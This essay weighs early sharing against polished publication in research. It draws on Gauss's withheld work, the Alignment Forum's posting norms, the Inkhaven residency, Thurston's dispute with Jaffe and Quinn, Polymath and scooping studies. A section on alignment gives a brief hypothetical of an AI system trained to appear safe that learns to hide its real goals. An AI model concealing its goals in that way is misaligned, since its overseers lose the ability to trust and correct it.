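# Gauss's "few but ripe" and the early sharing of rough ideas in AI alignment

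## Gauss's motto and the Alignment Forum's rule for posting

Carl Friedrich Gauss (1777–1855), a German mathematician, astronomer and physicist, published his theories only when he considered them complete and beyond criticism. His personal seal carried the Latin motto *pauca sed matura*, "few but ripe". The Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on making AI systems safe, takes nearly the opposite approach and invites researchers to post thoughts they would otherwise only mention to a colleague. Both practices address what to do with a rough idea, meaning a claim, argument or early result that its author has not fully checked, worked out or written up. The author can publish it as it stands or hold it back until it becomes polished work, meaning work that is checked, complete and written for readers outside the project.

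### What Gauss published and what he kept

Gauss came from a poor family in Brunswick and received a stipend from the local duke from age fourteen. He made his name in 1801 with a book on number theory, the *Disquisitiones Arithmeticae*, and with a calculation that let astronomers find the lost dwarf planet Ceres. At thirty he became director of the observatory at Göttingen, where he worked until his death. Numericana's *Carl Friedrich Gauss (1777-1855)* describes his coat of arms, which accompanied the motto, as a tree bearing seven fruits.

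Gauss published only about half of his recorded new ideas, according to Kenneth May's *Carl Friedrich Gauss* (2008) in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography. The rest stayed in notes, letters and reports to officials, and other mathematicians could not read them until many years later.

Gauss recorded some of it in a private diary that he kept from 1796 to 1814. Most of its 146 entries give a result in a line or so of Latin. The first, from March 1796, records that a ruler and compass are enough to construct a regular polygon with seventeen sides, the first progress on that problem in two thousand years. In July of that year he wrote "Eureka" in Greek letters and beside it "num = Δ + Δ + Δ", shorthand for the theorem that every whole number is the sum of three triangular numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on). An entry from October reads "Vicimus GEGAN", "we have conquered GEGAN". Nobody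 knew what GEGAN was until 1997, when the historian Kurt-R. Biermann found a manuscript suggesting that Gauss had reversed the initials of a Latin phrase about two branches of analysis. The diary gave Gauss a dated record of his discoveries, but anyone else would have learned very little from it. Scholars did not find it until the late 1890s.

Even in the work he published, Gauss hid how he had reached his results. He discovered much of his mathematics by experiment. He calculated long tables, looked for patterns, guessed at a theorem and only then looked for a proof. In print he gave the proof and, according to May, carefully and consciously removed every trace of the search. Leonhard Euler, the great mathematician of the previous generation, had let his readers follow his reasoning, including his wrong turns.

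Gauss's motto fits his mathematical theory much better than his working life as an astronomer. More than 7,000 letters to and from him survive, probably a fraction of the total, and he sent many short notices to journals when the matter was urgent. Between 1818 and 1828 he published 69 pieces, many of them reviews, reports of observations and solutions to particular problems. But his letters went mostly to astronomers and other practical scientists, and according to May, he never had a close collaborator or correspondent in pure mathematics.

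### Why he held work back

Colleagues urged Gauss to publish and sometimes scolded him for waiting. He answered that discovery was the easy part, and that he lacked either the time or the "serenity of mind" for the harder work of preparing a presentable account.

Much evidence supports him. In 1818 Gauss began a survey of the kingdom of Hanover, and for eight years he did the summer fieldwork with minimal help and spent the winters on the calculations. In 1820 he complained to the astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel that he could hardly do any connected theoretical work. Winnecke gives another example in *Gauss, ein Umriss seines Lebens und Wirkens* (1877). In the summer of 1831 Gauss began studying crystals, which were new to him. He devised a notation for describing them, built an attachment for measuring their angles, and accumulated observations, calculations and drawings. His second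 wife died that September. That autumn the physicist Wilhelm Weber arrived in Göttingen, and Gauss turned to physics with him. Gauss never published any of the crystal work, and William Miller of Cambridge later published essentially the same notation.

Felix Klein, the mathematician who directed the later volumes of Gauss's collected works, named four causes: personal worries, distractions, lack of encouragement and an overproduction of ideas. May thinks that the flood of ideas might have been enough by itself, because each new one stopped Gauss from developing the one before. Between 1796 and 1800 they came so fast that he could hardly write them down. The lack of encouragement was real too. When the young Gauss told his professor about the seventeen-sided polygon, the professor was not interested. (Fear of ridicule also played a part, at least in his silence about non-Euclidean geometry.)

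May thinks Gauss held work back because secrecy gave him an advantage, not because his standards were too high, as is usually said. Gauss did have high standards, but he met them easily once he had his results, and on May's account he published everything that was ready by normal standards. Giuseppe Piazzi spotted Ceres in January 1801 and then lost it. By December Gauss had calculated its orbit with methods nobody else had, and the feat seemed almost superhuman partly because he did not reveal them. He published his theory of orbits only in 1809, and he never published some of his calculating methods.

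Gauss also did not think that he lost credit by waiting. Priority, or recognition for making a discovery first, usually goes to the first person to publish, but Gauss dated it from the moment of discovery. He relied on private records, letters, cryptic remarks in print and, on one occasion, a published cipher to establish his dates.

Secrecy is a plausible motive for withholding the orbit methods, since rivals could have used them at once. But the evidence is circumstantial. May shows that Gauss benefited from keeping quiet, not that he kept quiet in order to benefit, and Gauss hotly denied this motive when Bessel suggested it. It is also hard to see what advantage he gained by leaving his crystal measurements unpublished. May's claim that Gauss published whatever was ready also looks too strong, given one of May's own examples. Gauss said that he had possessed his theory of lenses for forty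 years before he published it in 1841, because he had thought it too elementary. So he did hold that work back by some standard, but the standard was importance rather than finish.

Overload explains more of the cases than anything else. Gauss left behind much work that he had started but had no time to finish, so a researcher who cites him as a model of deliberate patience is in many cases mistaking a lack of time for patience.

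### The Alignment Forum

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the values people want them to. Alignment researchers worry most about very capable systems, because one with the wrong goals could do irreversible harm.

The team behind LessWrong, an open discussion site, launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 after a few months of public testing. The founders explained that two decades earlier they might have built a journal or a conference instead. Both rely on peer review, in which other specialists assess a work before it is accepted. The team thought an online forum could assess work faster and more thoroughly by having readers comment and vote after a post appears. They also considered that the field's researchers were scattered across many organisations and disagreed about methods and even about how hard the problem was.

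*Welcome & FAQ!*, the Forum's 2021 guide for newcomers, says that, as a rule of thumb, a thought is welcome as a post if a researcher would bring it up with someone at a workshop or with a colleague in the lab. The argument doesn't have to be finished. The guide also reports a survey of 34 early users, who rated on a five-point scale how often they wanted to see various kinds of post. New theoretical research scored 4.4, new machine-learning research 4.2, and informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions 4.1. The sample was tiny, the team had invited the users, and the question specified "high-quality" informal discussion, so the survey is weak evidence that readers want rough ideas as such, though it does suggest that they did not insist on papers.

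The Forum is much stricter about who may post. In 2021 it had between 50 and 100 members, who could post without review and could promote other people's writing from LessWrong. Professional work on alignment was not enough to qualify someone for membership. Anyone else could submit a post and get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence explaining any rejection. Meanwhile the post went up on LessWrong, where everyone could read it and reply. Members' posts also appear automatically on LessWrong.

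This last arrangement fits the rule of thumb a little awkwardly, because a stranger on LessWrong has only the text, while a lab colleague knows the background, can interrupt, and can usually tell a hunch from a considered view. Gauss had similar conversations in his letters to Bessel and other astronomers, but those stayed between the correspondents. The Forum's rule makes this sort of exchange public, so people the author has never met can use the idea, and can also misread it.

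Two customs reduce the risk of misreading. A quick take (formerly "shortform") is a short, informal post on either site. Readers know from the format not to expect polish, and LessWrong's front page has a separate section for quick takes. An epistemic status is a note at the top of a post where the author says how sure they are and how much work went into it. For example, an author might write that the argument took an afternoon and that no one else has checked it.

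### A post a day at Inkhaven

Some people in this community have taken the habit of frequent posting much further. In November 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, held Inkhaven, a month-long residency for bloggers in Berkeley, California. Gwern, who was a writing coach there, says in *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview* that residents had to write 500 words every day or the organisers would expel them.

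Inkhaven was for bloggers in general, and the organisers did not expect residents to post on LessWrong, but the reasoning behind it also applies to research. In the announcement, *The Inkhaven Residency*, the organiser Ben Pace recalled fellowships lasting months or years that had produced very little public writing, and argued that their members would have contributed far more by blogging regularly about their ideas. Publishing regularly would also stop writers from deceiving themselves about how good their work would be if they ever released it.

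Gwern has a simple model of why so little gets published. A scientific paper needs an idea, an experiment, an analysis, a write-up and a submission, and a failure at any stage means no paper. Suppose one scientist completes each stage with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.6. Over five stages, the first finishes about 3 percent of projects (0.5⁵) and the second about 8 percent (0.6⁵), two and a half times as many. Gwern speaks of a tenfold gap, which would take about a dozen stages, but small differences at each stage still compound over five. Gauss, by his own account, found the write-up hard, and a daily quota makes that stage as easy as possible.

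One early reader of the announcement doubted that daily posting would help with new ideas. The reader wrote that it suits people who already have a stock of thoughts and need a push to share them, but that it puts pressure on people still working out an idea to be readable too soon.

The results partly support this. According to *A Statistical Analysis of Inkhaven*, 41 people managed thirty posts in thirty days. The 36 who filled in a feedback form gave the format an average of 6.4, with a median of 7, and reported less growth in generating and articulating ideas than in other skills. One admitted to publishing "a lot of garbage filler". Another wanted to treat some delicate topics carefully, could not do so at that pace, and did not publish most of those posts. The quota kept that resident from slower work, as Gauss's flood of ideas had kept him from his.

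The extra posts also burdened readers. *Metric haven quick stats on how Inkhaven impacted LessWrong* reports that posts on the site rose 57 percent, from 477 to 749, and that only 24 people were behind the increase. The median vote score of everyone else's posts fell from 16 to 13. Votes are a crude measure, and a drop of that size may only mean that the same readers had more posts to read. At least one commenter complained of fatigue.

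After a second residency, Vishal Prasad's *Inkhaven 3* announced a third for 10 November to 11 December 2026. Prasad rejects the charge that the output was mostly poor and lists good posts that came out of the programme, though such a list doesn't show how good the typical post was. Prasad also wants better and more ambitious writing, and plans to get it mainly by choosing residents more strictly.

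### Three meanings of "ripe"

People who argue over whether an idea is ripe may mean different things by the word. They may mean that the idea is correct, with true claims and a sound argument for them. They may mean that it is complete, settling its question with no steps or cases missing. Or they may mean that it is written clearly enough for a reader outside the project to follow and check.

In Gauss's own work, correctness, rigour and clarity did not always go together. As a student he conjectured the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out as numbers grow larger. He was right, but nobody proved it until Jacques Hadamard did in 1896, a century later. The proofs in the *Disquisitiones* were in order, but the book was so austere that few people read it. May writes that mathematicians came to understand it fully only through the easier account in Peter Gustav Lejeune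 Dirichlet's lectures, published in 1863. In 1840 Gauss published a treatise on forces of attraction and repulsion. In May's judgement nobody surpassed its rigour for more than a century, but its main theorem was false, according to the mathematician Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin.

Under the Forum's rule of thumb, posts hardly need to be complete, since people raise half-worked thoughts with colleagues all the time. The standard for correctness is stricter. Authors need not be certain, but by custom they are expected to state how certain they are in an "epistemic status". Clear writing is the hardest of the three to do without, because readers who cannot follow a rough idea cannot tell its author what is wrong with it.

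## What mathematicians gained and lost by waiting

When Gauss held an idea back, someone else usually lost out. The best-documented case is the method of least squares, which astronomers, surveyors and statisticians still use.

### Least squares

The method of least squares combines measurements that disagree into one estimate by choosing the value with the smallest sum of squared errors. If three measurements of a length give 10, 11 and 15, the estimate is 12, because its squared errors sum to 4 + 1 + 9 = 14 and every other value gives a larger sum (11, for example, gives 17). For a single length, the estimate is just the average. The method becomes more valuable when a few unknown quantities, such as the numbers that define a comet's orbit, must fit many imperfect observations at once.

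The French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805, with a clear explanation and a worked example, in an appendix to a book on comets. Gauss published his own account in 1809. He called the method "our principle" and said he had used it since 1795. Legendre wrote to congratulate Gauss on the book but insisted that the method was his own, and in 1820 he attacked Gauss in a supplement to the comet book.

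Gauss had not published least squares before Legendre, so his claim to have used it first rests on indirect evidence, which Stephen Stigler (1981) examined piece by piece in *Gauss and the Invention of Least Squares*. Gauss's own account is a later recollection, and he sometimes gave the date as 1794. The mathematics was so easy for him that he might have used the method without seeing its importance until Legendre's book reminded him of it. His diary entry for 17 June 1798 mentions defending the calculus of probability against Laplace, which proves only that he was thinking about probability that month.

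Gauss also said that he had told three astronomers, Wilhelm Olbers, Bernhard von Lindenau and Franz Xaver von Zach, about the method of least squares before 1805. But in 1806 Lindenau explained the method in von Zach's journal, credited it to Legendre and did not mention Gauss. Two unsigned articles in the journal did the same in 1807. Olbers supported Gauss in print, but only in 1816, and Stigler attributes this to seven years of prodding. Oscar Sheynin (2014), in *Addenda to the Paper C.F. Gauss and the Method of Least Squares*, replies that Olbers agreed in 1812 to support Gauss in print, but published nothing in the next three years where such a statement would fit.

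The remaining evidence is a calculation Gauss described in a 1799 letter to a journal, about the French survey of the line from Dunkirk to Barcelona that fixed the length of the first metre. He had applied "my method" to the survey's four measured stretches, found a misprint in the data, and calculated that the earth is flattened at the poles by one part in 187. When Stigler tried to reproduce this using least squares and the usual formula of the time, he got one part in 158. With a more exact formula he matched Gauss's distance from pole to equator, but he never matched the distance and the flattening together. He still concluded that Gauss probably had least squares well before Legendre. Aivars Celmiņš (1998), in *The method of Gauss in 1799*, concluded from the same data that neither least squares nor any other approach Gauss mentioned could give Gauss's result.

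Sheynin accepts that no direct proof exists from before 1805, but argues that nobody can refute Gauss either. Gauss made many slips in his calculations, and he may have given some measurements more weight than others. But if an unrecorded slip or weighting can explain any mismatch, the 1799 figures can't count in Gauss's favour.

Waiting gave Gauss time to go deeper than Legendre. His 1809 account linked the method to probability and gave procedures for calculating the estimates. But he later rejected its justification for the method and published a new one in 1823. While he waited, astronomers and surveyors went without the method for up to ten years, and Legendre had to defend a discovery that he had openly published. Telling friends about the method was no substitute for publishing it. Stigler observes that if Gauss did explain it to them, they failed to grasp it, whereas Legendre's description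 caught on at once.

The dispute also shows that private records are weak proof of priority. Kenneth May, in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, thinks that Gauss's notes, letters and cipher convinced later generations of his priority. They did where he wrote the result down plainly, as with the theorem on triangular numbers, but his priority for least squares has been disputed for two centuries. A cipher is even weaker evidence because somebody has to solve it, and scholars were still publishing papers on Gauss's ciphers in the 1960s. Other researchers also cannot learn from a private record that they are repeating finished work.

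### Non-Euclidean geometry

Euclid built his geometry on five basic assumptions. The fifth, the parallel postulate, amounts to saying that through any point not on a straight line, exactly one line can pass that never meets the first. It seemed less obvious than the other four, and for about two thousand years mathematicians tried to derive it from them. They could not, because assuming that many such lines pass through the point also gives a consistent geometry. In that geometry, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees.

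Gauss had found some results of this kind before he entered university in 1795. In letters over the following decades, he said more and more clearly that he thought the postulate could not be proved. He hinted at this in public only once, in a book review of 1816, and later complained that critics had thrown mud at the idea. He encouraged others with similar ideas but advised them to keep quiet too.

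Nikolai Lobachevsky, at the University of Kazan in Russia, was the first to publish a non-Euclidean geometry, in 1829. János Bolyai, a young Hungarian army officer, had completed his own system by 1823, but he lost first place in print because it did not appear until 1832, as an appendix to a textbook by his father Farkas. According to Frank Swetz's *Mathematical Treasure* (2022), an obscure college press produced about 150 poorly printed copies.

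Farkas Bolyai, a university friend of Gauss's, sent him János's work. Gauss replied in March 1832 that he could not praise it, because "to praise it would be to praise myself". He wrote that he was astonished, and that the contents agreed almost entirely with his own thoughts of the past thirty to thirty-five years. A few weeks earlier he had told another friend that János was a genius of the first order, but János did not hear of this. János suspected a conspiracy to steal his ideas and never published again, although he filled more than 10,000 pages with mathematics. Gauss's letter may not have been the only reason, since hardly anyone else noticed the appendix.

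Lobachevsky got a warmer response about ten years later, when Gauss wrote him a letter of praise and arranged for the Göttingen Academy to make him a corresponding member. Gauss still would not support the new geometry in public.

Gauss's silence about the new geometry protected him from ridicule, and May considers his fear of it fully justified. Bolyai and Lobachevsky faced ridicule and neglect without his public support. May judges that Gauss's effect on the acceptance of the new geometry was neutral at best and on balance harmful, because people took his silence for agreement with the critics. The neglect lasted for decades and eased partly because the public learned, from the 1860s, that Gauss had privately believed in the new geometry.

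May also suggests that better communication from Gauss might have advanced mathematics by several decades, though it would have added nothing to his reputation. The estimate covers all of Gauss's work, not just his geometry. For example, a notebook of his from about 1819 contains calculations with quaternions, a number system in which a × b can differ from b × a. William Rowan Hamilton began his work on them in 1843. Nobody can test the estimate, and the history of the new geometry suggests that publication alone would not have been enough. Lobachevsky's work was in print from 1829 but had little effect. The new geometry lacked the backing of a mathematician others already trusted, which Gauss could have given in a page without finishing a theory of his own.

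### The *Disquisitiones* and its hint

The best argument for Gauss's practice is the *Disquisitiones Arithmeticae*, published in 1801. Before it, number theory was largely a collection of separate results. Gauss put them in order, solved some of the hardest open problems, and introduced the notation of congruence, in which two numbers are equivalent if they leave the same remainder when divided by a third (15 and 3 are congruent modulo 12, as on a clock). The book set the pattern of research for a century. Later mathematicians could rely on its theorems and move straight to new questions, which they could hardly have done with scattered conjectures.

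Gauss did not wait long to publish *Disquisitiones Arithmeticae*. It appeared when he was twenty-four, without an eighth section that he had not finished. He kept looking for new proofs of one of its central theorems, the law of quadratic reciprocity, which concerns the remainders left when square numbers are divided by primes. In 1817 he wrote that a new proof of a known truth is often at least as important as the discovery. He required a complete proof before publishing, but he was happy to improve on it afterwards.

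The book's great weakness was its austere style, which kept most readers away until Dirichlet's lectures of 1863. Leopold Kronecker, whom Sheynin quotes, blamed Gauss's habit of hiding how he had found his results. Gauss used to say that a good building should not show its scaffolding, though he admitted that his style hindered less experienced readers. This loss came from how he polished the book, not from the delay. He could have shown more of how he found his results without making any proof less rigorous.

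One short remark in the book had a large effect. Gauss opened the seventh section, on dividing a circle into equal parts, by mentioning that the same principles applied to other functions, including those that depend on the integral of 1/√(1 − x⁴). That integral gives the arc length of the lemniscate, a figure-of-eight curve, and leads to what mathematicians now call elliptic functions. Niels Henrik Abel and Carl Jacobi both said that a hint in the *Disquisitiones* had started their work on these functions, which they published in the late 1820s.

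Gauss's hint is an early case of intermediate disclosure, the practice of making partial results public while the work continues. It probably worked because readers had the full theory for the circle to work from and knew which integral to try next. It also spared Gauss some writing. When a journal editor asked him in 1828 for a paper on elliptic functions, he answered that Jacobi had treated the subject so well that he no longer needed to publish. But by then a quarter of a century had passed, and Abel and Jacobi had had to rediscover results that Gauss already had in his notes.

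### Jaffe and Quinn against Thurston

These cases are biased because the ideas that Gauss famously withheld turned out to be right. Historians can see what his colleagues lost through his silence, but not how many false leads it spared them. The best source on the damage that early claims can do is a dispute among mathematicians in the 1990s.

Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn (1993) wrote *Theoretical mathematics* when ideas from physics were drawing mathematicians towards arguments without full proofs. They objected to presenting speculation as established fact, but they did not want to suppress speculation itself, and they praised conjectures that had given whole fields a direction. Someone who proves a conjecture of X becomes known for it, while someone who fills in the details of a theorem by X gets little credit. If X claims the theorem too early, nobody has much reason to supply the proof,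 and other people cannot safely build on it. Jaffe and Quinn called the outcome a "dead area".

Jaffe had experienced something similar. In 1973 two respected Russian mathematicians, Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos, announced a result in quantum field theory that Jaffe and two colleagues were trying to prove. When no proof had appeared two years later, Jaffe's group resumed work and eventually found two proofs. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement. Jaffe and Quinn's example of Andrei Kolmogorov is less persuasive. In 1954 he announced a theorem about the stability of certain mechanical systems, with an outline too thin for others to reconstruct a proof. Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser supplied complete proofs for different cases in 1959 and 1962. But Jaffe and Quinn concede that the outline touched on the major ideas, and eight years is short compared with the delays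 that Gauss caused.

They proposed that authors label unproved work plainly. A paper should use "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", preferably with a warning in the title, and a major share of the credit should go to whoever supplies the proof. They also opposed formally publishing research announcements before a full paper existed, though they clarified in their 1994 *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that they did not object to circulating them informally.

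One of Jaffe and Quinn's examples was William Thurston, an American geometer who had announced a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces. According to them, the lack of a full published proof had become a "roadblock" for many researchers. Thurston replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) with an account of two fields he had worked in. The essay was partly a defence of his own conduct, a context that *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) describes as often forgotten.

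Thurston first worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, a little like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems and published the most important in respectable papers. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field, and mathematicians were advising one another not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought interesting questions remained. He blamed the departures on his papers, which assumed background that few readers had, and on how little credit was left for others. He had included hints, but most readers could not understand remarks such as one about the "helical wobble" of a foliation.

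Thurston did the reverse with three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that all of them can be broken into pieces with a few standard kinds of geometry, and proved this for a large class called Haken manifolds. Hardly any topologists then knew the geometry he was using, so he put most of his effort into explaining his way of thinking and was slow to publish proofs of theorems he knew how to prove. Every couple of months he sent out notes from his graduate course, eventually to about 1,200 people. Readers found them inspiring but reported spending three weeks of a seminar on the details of one passage. Other mathematicians found their own proofs, developed new concepts on the way and earned credit for them. Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture in 2002 and 2003 by a different route, as Thurston had thought likely.

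Thurston's comparison is suggestive, but it is one man's account of two fields that differed in more than how he published. He was already famous when he sent out the notes, and he acknowledged that people accepted his theorem partly because they believed in him, which an unknown researcher could not count on. Jaffe and Quinn did not say how many people the missing proof had held up. Despite their quarrel, both sides thought that mathematicians gave too much credit to the person who claims a theorem, and Thurston explicitly opposed any weakening of the standard of proof. His rough notes on three-dimensional spaces show that unpolished work can bring people into a field if the author explains the ideas and keeps answering questions, while his finished papers on foliations show that polished work can drive people away.

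They disagreed more sharply about written proofs. Thurston thought that mathematical knowledge is held mainly by a community of people who talk to each other, with documents in support. He cited Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed on the strength of its main ideas before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn replied that the details were still inconclusive that December. The proof contained a gap, which Wiles closed with Richard Taylor's help in 1994. The experts had judged the approach correctly, but they had no proof until then. Jaffe and Quinn added that an unreliable literature does most harm to people far from the main centres and to later generations, who depend on what others wrote down, and least to leading figures, who can judge new work for themselves.

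### How far this carries over to alignment

A proof settles a mathematical claim for good, but few claims in alignment can be settled that way. Suppose a researcher argues that training an AI system to appear safe could teach it to hide its real goals. Experiments on existing systems can make this claim more or less likely, but they cannot settle it for systems that nobody has built yet. Some alignment work consists of theorems or repeatable experiments, and the lessons from mathematics apply to it almost unchanged.

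Gauss's practice is harder to follow when an alignment argument is informal. Gauss could usually tell on his own when a proof was complete. A lone alignment researcher can't tell this about an informal argument and has to find its weak points largely through other people's objections, so another year of private polishing may improve the writing without fixing the mistakes. Jaffe and Quinn themselves thought that Thurston's analysis might suit other sciences better than mathematics, because those sciences have weaker tools for establishing what is reliable.

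The same weakness makes Jaffe and Quinn's warning more serious in alignment. In mathematics, a counterexample or a failed attempt at a proof can expose a false conjecture. A false but persuasive argument about future AI systems may circulate for years, and most people who read it on LessWrong are in the position of Jaffe and Quinn's distant readers. Labelling therefore matters at least as much in alignment, but "theorem" and "conjecture" are too coarse as labels. An epistemic status can rate each part of an argument separately.

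Mathematicians' rule for credit is harder to apply to alignment. In mathematics, everyone can see when a conjecture becomes a theorem, and the person who proved it gets the recognition. When an alignment researcher turns someone else's rough idea into a careful argument, there is no such clear moment, and others may think the researcher only filled in the details.

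## How to decide whether an idea should go out now

A researcher with a rough idea has to weigh whether readers would find a flaw sooner than the author, whether posting would secure credit or lose it to someone else, how much of other people's time a rough text would take, and whether the idea could do harm. Economists have measured the effects of early sharing and of losing a race for credit, but in fields where good results are much easier to tell from bad ones than in alignment. There is little evidence on readers' time or harm beyond rough calculations and a few cases.

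### Will readers find the flaw sooner?

Other people know things the author does not, so they may see at once that an idea is hopeless. But people who work alone are less likely to copy each other, and between them they may try more approaches.

Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani tested both effects in a field experiment, which they reported in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (2015). They recruited 733 people from TopCoder, a website that runs programming contests, and gave them two weeks to write an algorithm for annotating genetic sequences. Software scored every submission for accuracy and speed. They divided the participants at random into three groups of similar skill. Members of the first group could see each other's scores but not each other's code until the contest ended (final disclosure). In the second group, every submission appeared immediately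 and anyone could reuse it (intermediate disclosure). The third group worked privately for the first week and openly for the second. The second group had the same total prize money as the first, but half of it went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

| | Closed to the end | Closed, then open | Open throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
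| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Openness discouraged participation. Only 14 percent of the open group submitted anything, against 19 percent of the closed group, and participants reported working 10.0 hours instead of 14.1. They also tried fewer approaches. But they read each other's code heavily, about 34 submissions each, and their best result was far better than the closed group's. The gain was all near the top, and the median score was slightly lower in the open group, at 11 against 13.

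Boudreau and Lakhani ran each arrangement only once, and they warn that the open group's better result may not hold elsewhere. They are more confident that early sharing helps people build on each other's work but weakens their incentives and narrows the search. The group that switched from closed to open halfway had nearly as many participants and approaches as the closed group, and it beat that group's best score. One trial can't establish that a private start is best, but it is a reason to work on an idea alone for a while before showing it to anyone.

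The automatic scoring showed participants in the open group which code worked best, so when they converged, they converged on good approaches. Readers of an alignment argument have only votes and comments to go by, and could just as easily converge on a popular mistake.

On 27 January 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to help find an elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem by posting partial thoughts as comments. The theorem concerns a game like noughts and crosses on a board with many dimensions. If a player marks some fixed proportion of the squares, however small, the marks must include a complete line once the board has enough dimensions. Mathematicians had known since 1991 that this was true, but the existing proof used advanced tools from other fields.

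Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments, according to an article by Gowers and Michael Nielsen quoted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009). On 10 March Gowers announced that he was confident they had a proof. He credited the speed partly to criticism. He told Scientific American for *Project Polymath* (2010) that mathematicians can spend weeks or months on an approach that another expert would recognise as a dead end, and that public comments expose such mistakes sooner.

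Six professional mathematicians did most of the work in the Polymath project, so it was smaller than it looked. Writing the paper took much longer than finding the proof, because the argument was scattered across hundreds of comments. Terence Tao, one of the six, later said that the method "hasn't turned out to be a game-changer". In *Strength in numbers* (2014) he explained that it suits problems that interest many mathematicians and split into parts, many of which could be solved with known techniques. Projects that seemed to need a genuinely new idea had not gone well.

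Tao's conditions are a useful test for a rough idea in alignment. If the author can point to the doubtful step and readers already know enough to check it, the readers will probably find a flaw faster than the author would. If the idea is still too vague for anyone to check, comments are unlikely to supply what is missing. Gowers and Thurston were already famous, whereas an unknown researcher may get no replies, and that silence is not a sign that the argument is sound.

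### Does posting secure credit or give it away?

Many researchers keep ideas back because they fear that someone else will publish the result first. A LessWrong commenter described a milder version of this fear, saying they were often reluctant to mention early ideas in case other people finished them properly and took the credit. The commenter usually shared the ideas anyway, and thought such reluctance slowed the whole research community down.

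Before Polymath began, Gowers raised the danger that someone might take a good idea from the discussion and rush to publish it alone. He answered, in a remark quoted in the blog post *Tim Gowers experiment in collaborative* (2009), that blogs and forums are completely public, and so is their history. Tao made the same point to Scientific American, saying that it is hard to copy a contribution and pass it off as original when every small one is on the public record. A dated post would have spared Gauss his dispute with Legendre, but it proves only who said something first. Other people may still give more credit to whoever makes the idea work.

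The best measurements of what researchers lose by being scooped come from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules. Journals require researchers to upload each structure to a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, before publication, and the database usually keeps it hidden for two to six months. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025) used the upload dates to find 1,611 races in which separate teams had finished the same structure before either result was public.

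The losers did worse, but not disastrously. Their papers were 2.6 percent less likely to be published and received 21 percent fewer citations. Most of the citation gap arose because losers ended up in less prestigious journals. Among papers in the same journal, the gap was only 4 percent. Losing hurt beginners' careers more. Their later work received 34 percent fewer citations, compared with 16 percent fewer for experienced scientists.

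Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 percent and the resulting loss of citations at 59 percent. The measured figures were 3 percent and 21 percent. Multiplying the biologists' two estimates gives an expected loss of about 16 percent of a paper's citations, roughly 25 times the 0.6 percent given by the measured figures.

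This should reassure a researcher whose work is nearly finished, but it is less relevant to one with a rough idea. The 3 percent covers only the last few months of a project, and somebody who holds an idea back for years runs a much greater risk. The losing teams had also completed the work themselves, and nobody has measured how much credit goes to a person who posts half an idea that someone else then finishes. The loss in alignment is also harder to predict because forum posts don't go through a journal. They don't depend on an editor's taste for novelty, which removes one cause of the penalty, but no editor or reviewer makes people cite earlier work.

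Reputation also affects how citations are split. When a well-known lab beat an unknown one, it received 65 percent of the pair's citations and the unknown lab received 35 percent. When the unknown lab came first, its share rose, but only to 46 percent. A newcomer to alignment therefore has good reason to publish a dated record of an idea, but the date alone may not bring equal recognition.

Competition for credit can also damage the work itself. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein start from a model in which scientists choose how long to develop a project. More time improves the result but raises the risk that a rival publishes first. Important projects attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work and do it worst.

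The protein data fit this prediction. Hill and Stein used facts available before each project began to predict how many citations a structure would earn. Scientists finished structures near the top of the predicted range more than two months faster than those near the bottom, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Important proteins might be harder to solve, which could also lower quality, so Hill and Stein made the same comparison for publicly funded groups that cared less about publishing first. For these groups, the link between importance and poor quality was weaker. In a separate survey experiment across several sciences, researchers who believed a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

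Later teams repaired most of the poor structures, but usually by running a new experiment, which typically cost $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. But the scientists who produced the poor structures had presented hurried work as finished, which is different from posting an idea and admitting that it is rough. An early post could reduce the pressure to rush if readers give its author some credit straight away, but it could also start a race by showing rivals where to look. Structural biologists rarely share results before publication, so the data don't show which effect would be stronger.

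### What does a rough text cost its readers?

Polishing a text takes the author time but saves readers time. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when the time saved exceeds the time spent.

Suppose that polishing an idea takes 40 hours, and that 60 percent of ideas have a fatal flaw that readers would spot. An author who polishes every idea before sharing it wastes an average of 0.6 × 40 = 24 hours per idea. An author who shares a rough version learns about the flaw before doing that work. But suppose the rough version takes each reader 10 extra minutes. The 24 hours are 1,440 minutes, so 144 readers would together lose as much time as the author saves. With more readers than that, sharing the rough version wastes more time than it saves.

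The general formula is:

break-even number of readers = (chance of a fatal flaw × hours of polishing saved) ÷ extra hours per reader

The result changes quickly with the assumptions. Authors often discover mistakes while writing out an argument. If the author finds the flaw halfway through polishing, a bad idea wastes only 20 hours, the average saving falls to 12 hours, and the break-even point drops to 72 readers. If the author finds no flaws while polishing but readers catch only a quarter of the fatal ones, the saving is 6 hours and the break-even point is 36 readers.

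Showing the draft to five chosen colleagues looks much better, since it takes only 50 minutes of their time in total. Even if they catch only half the fatal flaws, they save the author 12 hours on average, over fourteen times as long as they spend. By this estimate, it is better to show almost any idea to a small private audience first, unless the author has no suitable colleagues or needs knowledge that none of them has.

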